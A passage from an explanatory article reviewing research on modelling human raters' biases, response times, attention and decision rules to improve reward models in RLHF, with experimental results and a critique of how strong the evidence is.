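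β = σ(k × (θ − D)).

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before it loses much of its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. One trusted choice then outweighs three suspicious ones. If the judge can separate them only weakly, with D values of 0.45 and 0.55, the three suspicious choices together outweigh the trusted one.

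The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, where people rely too heavily on the first information they receive. They paired each correct answer with the answer the bias would lead people to give. They then generated the labels themselves, without human raters, and made the biased answer win a fixed share of the time.

They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and measured how often the language model correctly answered 2,900 new questions. Before this training, it answered 42% correctly.

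| Share of labels favouring the biased answer | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β lowered for suspected bias |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 48% | 83% |
| Three quarters | 2% | 68% |
| Five sixths | 2% | 54% |

With a fixed β, a three-quarters majority for the wrong answer produced a language model that was almost always wrong. Setting β to other fixed values, or choosing it at random, didn't help.

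### Who checks the bias detector?

The judge for this large set of questions was a version of Mistral-7B, a small open language model. The researchers tested it on 20 examples with known answers for each bias and reversed its verdicts for any bias it consistently got backwards. After this correction, it identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs. On a smaller set of 205 questions, a version of ChatGPT did so in 98% of pairs.

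How well the method worked depended on how often the judge detected the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, the language model's accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four that the judge detected less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 percentage point.

These tests were unusually favorable to the judge because every pair contained one correct answer and one biased answer, so identifying the biased answer also identified the wrong one. The judge did this 82% of the time, while the simulated raters chose the correct answer only 25% of the time. A developer could have ignored the raters and trained on the judge's choices. The baselines varied only β, so the results don't show whether combining the judge with the raters works better than using the judge alone.

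If raters were comparing real essays or advice, the judge would have to determine whether a rater chose the longer answer for its content or its length, and researchers would have few known answers to check the judge's verdict against.

The method needs little extra human labour and no hand-written mathematical model of each bias, which weakens the objection that rater models depend on hand-built psychology. But if the judge shares the raters' preference for longer responses, it won't lower β for the labels that matter most.

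### Response time

A rater who answers immediately may have a stronger preference than one who hesitates. Psychologists often represent this with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one option. If v is how much better option A seems to the person and b is the threshold, the person picks A with probability σ(2bv) and, on average, decides faster when v is far from zero.

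*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that this cognitive model becomes the Bradley-Terry model if one ignores response times. The formula behind reward models is therefore compatible with at least one cognitive model, but leaves out that model's predictions about response times.

Response time can help when raters want different things. Suppose three quarters of raters prefer A by 1 point and the rest prefer B by 4 points, with b at 0.5. A gets 55% of the votes, although the average preference favours B by 0.25 points. The raters who prefer B decide in about half the time, so a developer who recorded response times could detect their stronger preference.

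Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. They assume that everyone follows a drift-diffusion model with the same threshold.

Researchers tested the method on 98 people who had chosen between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They described each person's preferences by two weights, for money and delay, and measured the angle between the estimated weights and the true average. With 5,000 choices, the estimate was off by about 4 degrees when it used response times as well as choices, and by 6 to 7 degrees when it used choices alone. The improvement required no extra labels. However, choosing between payments is much simpler than comparing two essays.

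Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested response times on text. They assumed only that, among similar comparisons, a person's faster answers usually reflect stronger preferences. Their method ranks comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones.

With simulated raters, a model that used response times matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. With 227 real crowdworkers from MultiPref, response times were not a useful signal. The researchers suggest that the raters' other tasks, such as explaining their choices, may have obscured the connection between speed and preference.

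Kaufmann and colleagues also tried other signs of a strong preference in place of speed. Using raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair improved accuracy by 3.0 points, and this version needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary model.

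Measuring agreement is expensive for a developer who would otherwise buy one label per pair, because collecting four labels each for 70% as many pairs would take 2.8 times as many labels. The experiment doesn't show whether the same money would have been better spent on new pairs, but a developer who already has several labels for each pair can use them at no extra labelling cost.

Response times add information that a choice alone lacks, so the form of the judgment limits a rater model less than it first appears. But they don't show whether a preference is mistaken. A rater with a strong bias toward long answers will choose them quickly, and a developer who gives quick choices more weight may amplify that bias.

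### Limited attention

Raters may also split evenly because the important difference between two responses is hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this as

log odds of picking A = c + β × (u(A) − u(B)).

Here, β is the attention a rater gives to a comparison, and c is a tendency unrelated to quality, such as favouring a familiar format. Both can differ between comparisons. In one of Xing's examples, response A is 1 point better than B, B is 1 point better than C, and c is always zero. The table uses one of the values for which Xing reports the result.

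| Comparison | True gap | Attention, β | Log odds | Raters who pick the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

Most raters choose correctly in all three comparisons. But if each comparison appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry model puts B about 1.1 points above C and A only about 1.0 points above C, so it ranks B first. In the earlier example of uneven error rates, comparing the top two responses directly would have corrected the ranking. Here the ranking is wrong even though the data include that comparison.

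Xing looked for signs of this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena. If one score per language model explained the votes, the log odds would add up to zero around any loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. In the table they add up to 2.

After filtering, the Arena data had 15,001 real votes on 32 language models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores could represent was 4.2% of the total, versus an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The excess was statistically significant, but it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also come from pooling different people and prompts rather than from limited attention.

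A single score per model fits the votes in this dataset very well. Even the best set of scores lost about 0.003 bits of information per comparison, but part of that loss was sampling noise. Single scores may fit less well for individual responses, where attention can vary more.

Xing also used an existing experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The true difference in closeness affected the most sensitive person's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive person's. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. These results support the idea that attention and skill vary between people, but they come from a visual task with known answers.

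The number of labels needed to identify the better of two responses is roughly proportional to 1/β², where β measures raters' attention, so doubling their attention would reduce the number needed by about three quarters. This strengthens the case for managing raters, since a rater model can only estimate how low β was, not raise it.

### Learning the rules people use

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the rules people follow when they compare two options. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. They saw four or five features of each patient, such as the number of dependents and the years of life the transplant would add.

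The model first learns how a person simplifies each feature and then combines the results, for example with the Bradley-Terry formula. One participant cared a lot about whether a patient had any dependents but much less about whether the patient had one or two. Logistic regression can't represent this threshold because it gives each feature a fixed weight.

The researchers compared the methods on choices they had held back. The simulated people followed rules that participants in an earlier study had described.

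| Model | 15 real participants | 40 real participants | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion, using response times | 89% | 88% | Not tested |

All the models learned from the same choices, so none had more labelled data than the others. For real people, learning the rules improved accuracy by at most 1 point over logistic regression. Its main benefit was that participants could inspect an explanation of the choice.

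The kidney study also had an advantage over work on text, because the researchers knew which few features each person saw, whereas a rater can react to almost anything in an essay. Cousins and colleagues don't treat people's rules as mistakes. A participant who ignores the difference between one dependent and two may believe that this difference shouldn't affect who gets a kidney.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what an evaluator believes an AI system did. If an evaluator approves of an answer because they believe the system checked its sources, their feedback depends on that belief, which may be false. Lang and Forré analyse mathematically how a model of such beliefs could help developers infer what the evaluator values.

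### Use in production

None of these studies describes a major laboratory using an explicit rater model to train its production reward model. Raj writes that RLHF pipelines usually omit corrections for individual raters, even though these are standard in other fields. Echenique and colleagues say that standard alignment datasets don't yet record response times, though MultiPref evidently includes them. Xing says that annotation platforms typically record response times and could release them.

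This is only moderate evidence against adoption, because a company could weight its raters by reliability without mentioning it.

Scale AI's 2019 system is the closest documented case of an explicit rater model in a language-model project, but OpenAI's training loss ignored the system's reliability estimates. Outside language modelling, the organisers of CLIC, an image-compression competition, use a simple rater model based on Elo ratings to combine people's comparisons and rank the entries. A reward model, however, has to score responses that no person has seen.

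### What the small gains can't show

A sceptic can make a good case from these results for spending a developer's limited budget on more comparisons or a larger reward model instead of on rater models. Response times didn't help with real comparisons of text, and learned rules added at most 1 point of accuracy. By the rough estimate above, reliability weights could add only about as much. Agreement between raters helped more, but it required four opinions on each pair. The largest improvement came from simulated raters and a judge that often had the right answer.

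But as the earlier example of padded answers showed, accuracy at predicting raters' choices can't show whether a model corrects errors that raters share. In the bias experiment where three quarters of the labels favoured the wrong answer, a reward model that always preferred the wrong answer would have predicted 75% of the labels, while one that always preferred the correct answer would have predicted only 25%.

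The kidney study and Raj's main experiment both measured how well a model predicts people's own judgments, so neither could have detected this kind of improvement. RewardBench 2 is a more independent test because its comparisons don't come from the MultiPref raters, but Kaufmann and colleagues used it to test a method that gives more weight to judgments on which raters agree, and so would strengthen any error the raters share.

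The case for larger gains is therefore still mostly theoretical. To test it fairly, researchers would plant errors in answers, have real people compare them, and train reward models with and without a rater model at the same total cost, including the cost of any known answers. They would also need to train a version only on the judge's choices, to show whether the rater model had learned from people or simply replaced them.
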